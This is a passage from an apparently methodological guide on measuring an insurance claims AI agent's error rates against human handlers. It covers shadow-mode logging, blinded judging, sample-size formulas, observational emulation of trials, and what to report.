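Handlers decide the sampled claims as usual, and their decisions take effect. The agent processes the same claims in shadow mode, and the insurer logs the agent's decision on each claim and whether the agent would have escalated it. Any handoffs that customers or supervisors start would appear only in the live trial.

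The agent and the people need access to the same information, which is hard to arrange because either might want to ask the customer for a receipt. One solution is for a clerk to collect a standard set of documents for each sampled claim in advance and release each document only on request. Both sides should also have the same search tools and deadline. They don't need to spend the same amount of time on a claim, since the agent's speed is part of what the insurer is paying for.

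The handlers should be the people who would otherwise do this work, with their normal workload. If the sampled claims look like any others in their queue, they won't take special care over them. Handlers may also refer difficult claims to a senior colleague. The insurer should track these referrals and include the final decisions in the human error rate, because otherwise that rate would also cover only the cases that were kept.

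### Step 4: Have blinded judges settle the truth

Complaints are a poor guide to errors, because few customers complain about receiving money they weren't owed. Suppose that of the agent's 30 errors on the 800 claims it kept, 20 are wrong payments and 10 are wrong refusals. If half of the customers wrongly refused complain and nobody else does, the insurer learns of 5 errors and calculates an error rate of 0.6%.

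Two experienced assessors should separately judge claims from the sample, whether or not anyone complained, without seeing what the agent or the handler decided. A third should resolve any disagreement. The STARD-AI checklist likewise covers whether the people who established the right answer knew the test's result, and how experienced they were.

The judges don't have to review every claim because, as in the Wisconsin bail study, only disagreements affect the difference between the two error rates. If the agent's errors and the handlers' are unrelated among claims of similar difficulty, the two sides would disagree on about 41 of 800 kept claims. The judges could review all 41, plus a random sample of the rest so that the insurer can also estimate each error rate. The judges should see the two groups mixed together, so that they can't tell which claims the two sides disagreed on.

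### Step 5: Compare within levels of difficulty

The insurer should record each claim's difficulty when it arrives, using details such as the type of loss, the amount and the age of the policy, but nothing that depends on how the agent or the person handled the claim. If a claim counted as hard only when a handler spent over an hour on it, a tricky claim that a handler misjudged in ten minutes would count as easy.

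Separate error rates for easy and hard claims remain useful if the mix changes, for instance in a winter with twice as many hard claims.

If the agent and people handle separate groups of claims, each group needs about 290 hard claims of the kind the agent keeps to distinguish the agent's 30% error rate on hard claims from people's 20%. Only one incoming claim in 20 is both hard and kept, so a plain random sample would need 5,800 claims per group. If the insurer samples hard claims at four times the rate of easy ones, about 2,300 per group are enough. It must then give each easy claim four times the weight of a hard one when calculating overall error rates.

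### Step 6: Follow escalated claims to the end

In the live trial, the insurer should follow each escalated claim until the customer has a final decision. hamel.dev recommends logging how long the customer waits, what the person does, and whether that person had enough context. It also suggests checking whether each handoff was necessary.

The percentage of labour an agent saves may be lower than its coverage, the percentage of claims it keeps. Suppose an easy claim takes a handler 30 minutes and a hard one 80, and each escalated claim takes 10 more because the handler has to read the agent's notes. People working alone would need about 667 hours for 1,000 claims. With the agent, they would spend about 258 hours on the 200 it escalates, a saving of 61% even though the agent keeps 80% of the claims.

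Averages can hide delays in the same way. Suppose every customer used to wait five days. Now the agent keeps 80% of claims, which take one day, and escalates the other 20%, which take nine. The average wait has fallen to 2.6 days, but customers with escalated claims wait nearly twice as long as before.

The insurer should also describe its handlers, including their experience and their training with the agent. Researchers running early trials of medical AI often treat the clinicians as participants because results can depend as much on them as on the patients.

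### How many claims to sample

Researchers usually choose a sample that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and each side gets separate claims, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

| Comparison | Error rates | Claims per group |
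|---|---|---|
| Agent and people on kept claims | 3.75% and 2.19% | 1,850 |
| Agent and people on all claims | 7.6% and 4.8% | 1,160 |
| People with the agent and people alone | 6.05% and 4.8% | 5,150 |

The first row counts only kept claims, so each group would need about 2,300 incoming claims. The agent would also have to silently process the group assigned to people, to identify the claims it would have kept. The third comparison needs the most claims because its two rates are close. It would need even more if handlers differ in skill, since claims decided by the same handler aren't fully independent.

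#### Why pairs need fewer claims

When both sides decide the same claims, the required number depends on how often exactly one of them errs. If $D$ is the share of such claims and $\delta$ is the difference between the two error rates, the formula in PAMLj's *Paired Samples Proportions*, a guide to power-analysis software, becomes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

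The more errors the two sides share, the smaller $D$ is and the fewer claims the insurer needs. Comparing the two sides on kept claims takes 3,700 claims in total with separate groups. The table shows how many claims it takes with pairs.

| Share of people's errors that the agent also makes | Kept claims needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,900 |
| 18% | 1,650 |
| Half | 1,200 |
| All | 500 |

The insurer would find 18% if the two sides had nothing in common except that both struggle with hard claims. In practice, the share is unknown beforehand, and estimating $D$ usually takes a pilot study, according to NIVEDI's online *Sample Size Calculator*.

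Pairing also reduces the effect of judges' mistakes. Suppose the judges give the wrong verdict on 2% of claims. With separate groups, the measured error rates become 5.6% and 4.1%, and the number of claims needed rises from 1,850 to about 3,200 per group. With pairs, a wrong verdict cancels out on any claim where both sides agree, so the number needed rises only from 1,650 to about 1,800.

### Using records when a trial isn't possible

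An insurer that has already introduced the agent may have only its records to work from. Medical researchers in this position use target trial emulation, in which they describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then match each part to their data. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, provides a 21-item checklist for such studies.

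If the agent started work in the insurer's northern region in March and in the south in September, the records from March to August could be used in place of a trial.

| Part of the trial | Ideal version | Version from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claims included | All new household claims | All those reported from March to August |
| Assignment | At random | By region |
| Start of follow-up | When the insurer assigns the claim | When the customer reports it |
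| Outcome | Judges' verdict | Judges' verdict on a random sample of old files |
| Comparison | Between assigned services | Between regions, whoever made the final decision |

The last row prevents the distortion that handoffs cause. Each northern claim belongs to the agent's group from the day it arrives, even if the agent escalates it an hour later. Suppose each region has 1,000 claims and the agent escalates 200 of its own. If the insurer moves those 200 into the people's group, people appear to err on 6.5% of claims and the agent on 3.75%. If every claim stays in its original group, the service with the agent errs on 6.05% and people alone on 4.8%.

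Regions may differ in other ways, such as how often their pipes freeze. The insurer can adjust for differences it recorded when claims arrived, but has to assume that no others matter. Comparing the regions' error rates before March would help test that assumption.

Estimating how the agent would do if nobody ever took over is harder. Cashin and colleagues explain that estimating the effect of following a treatment plan in full requires further assumptions, because people may depart from the plan for reasons that also affect the outcome. The insurer's records would have to capture every reason for a handoff that also affects the outcome.

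### When the two sides never decide the same claims

Adjustment can't replace missing evidence about claims that only one side ever decides. The best remedy depends on which side is missing.

#### The agent never decides them

If the agent always escalates certain claims, the insurer can log what the agent would have decided, as in step 3. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that such logs can be used to measure how much each handoff helps. In the example, people err on 15.25% of the escalated claims and the agent would have erred on 23%, so handing them over prevents 7.75 errors per 100 escalated claims. That is only 1.55 per 100 claims overall, the kind of figure researchers usually report.

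The logs can also show who benefits from handoffs. In a test on chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that handing images to people raised accuracy on those images by up to 26 percentage points for men. The gains for women were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Without such logs, the insurer can still compare claims on either side of the threshold, using a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the agent escalates every claim on which its confidence is below 70%. People then decide the claims at 69% and the agent decides those at 71%, although the two groups should be about equally difficult. A sudden change in the error rate at 70% therefore shows how much the handoff affects errors on claims near the threshold.

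The method assumes that each side's accuracy changes smoothly around the threshold, which data can disprove but never confirm. It also doesn't cover claims far from the threshold, such as those at 20% confidence. When Palomba and colleagues tried it on four real datasets, most estimates weren't statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

#### People never decide them

Once the agent is in use, handlers may stop seeing the claims it keeps, so the insurer can send them a small random sample of those claims. If the agent keeps 40,000 claims a year, 4% would provide 1,600, close to the number needed for the paired comparison. Reviewing these claims would also keep the handlers in practice. Records from before the insurer began using the agent are a weaker substitute, because policies and fraud may have changed since.

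Some conditions have no human equivalent. For example, the agent might approve a claim within a minute at 3 a.m., when no handler is at work. The insurer could have people decide the same claim the next morning, but this would compare only the decisions, not the value of a fast answer. To include that value, the insurer has to compare the two services as a whole.

If the insurer can't obtain either side's missing decisions, it should limit its conclusion to the claims that both sides decide and report what share of all claims these make up. It can give bounds for the rest.

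### What to report

The table gives a minimum report, filled in with results the insurer might get over six months. It assumes a paired test on 4,000 claims and a separate trial with 6,000 claims in each service. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Agent version 3.1, confidence threshold 70% |
| Claims received and excluded | 26,000 received; 1,000 excluded, all above £50,000 |
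| Handoffs | 800 of 4,000 claims, all started by the agent |
| Coverage | 80% of tested claims, 77% of claims received |
| Share of hard claims | 20% of tested claims, 6% of kept claims |
| Source of the right answers | Two blinded judges, with a third for disagreements |
| Errors on 3,200 kept claims | Agent 120 (3.75%), people 70 (2.19%); difference 1.6 points (0.8 to 2.3) |
| Errors on all 4,000 claims | Agent 304 (7.6%), people 192 (4.8%); difference 2.8 points (1.8 to 3.8) |
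| Error rates by difficulty | Easy: agent 2%, people 1%; hard: agent 30%, people 20% |
| Errors in the trial, per 6,000 claims | With the agent 363 (6.05%), without it 288 (4.8%); difference 1.25 points (0.4 to 2.1) |
| Average wait | With the agent 2.6 days (9 for escalated claims), without it 5 days |
| Handlers' time per claim received | With the agent 15.5 minutes, without it 40 minutes |
| Claims still open at the end | None |

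The table has a row for open claims because unresolved claims are likely to be hard, and leaving them out would lower the error rate of whichever service had more of them. It also includes the mix of difficulty, for the same reason that Scanlon and colleagues, in the RAVE checklist, ask researchers to describe both sides' driving.

### Is the whole-system error rate enough?

A manager might object that only the trial matters, because customers care whether the decision is right, not who made it. Chatrath and colleagues similarly argue that a company can't decide whether to use an agent from its accuracy alone, because the result also depends on whether the agent's errors reach a person and what the review costs. They assumed that human reviewers were right 90% of the time, and this limited the whole system's accuracy to 90% under every escalation policy for all 16 agents.

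The manager is right if the decision is whether to deploy the agent. The trial shows that using the agent would add 12.5 errors per 1,000 claims and save 61% of the handlers' time, and the insurer can decide whether the time saved is worth the extra errors.

But the whole-system error rate can mislead an insurer that wants to remove the handlers. In the earlier variant of the example, where the AI errs on 0.5% of easy claims and hands over every hard one, the whole system does better than people alone (4.4% against 4.8%). If the insurer removes its handlers because of this result, the agent has to decide the hard claims too, and the error rate rises to 6.4%. The insurer could have foreseen this only from the comparison on all claims.

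An insurer is more likely to reduce its staff gradually, by lowering the confidence threshold so that the agent keeps more claims. It then needs evidence about the claims just below the current threshold, which the agent would take over next. If people err on 12% of those claims and the agent would err on 20%, every 100 claims that move to the agent will add about eight errors.
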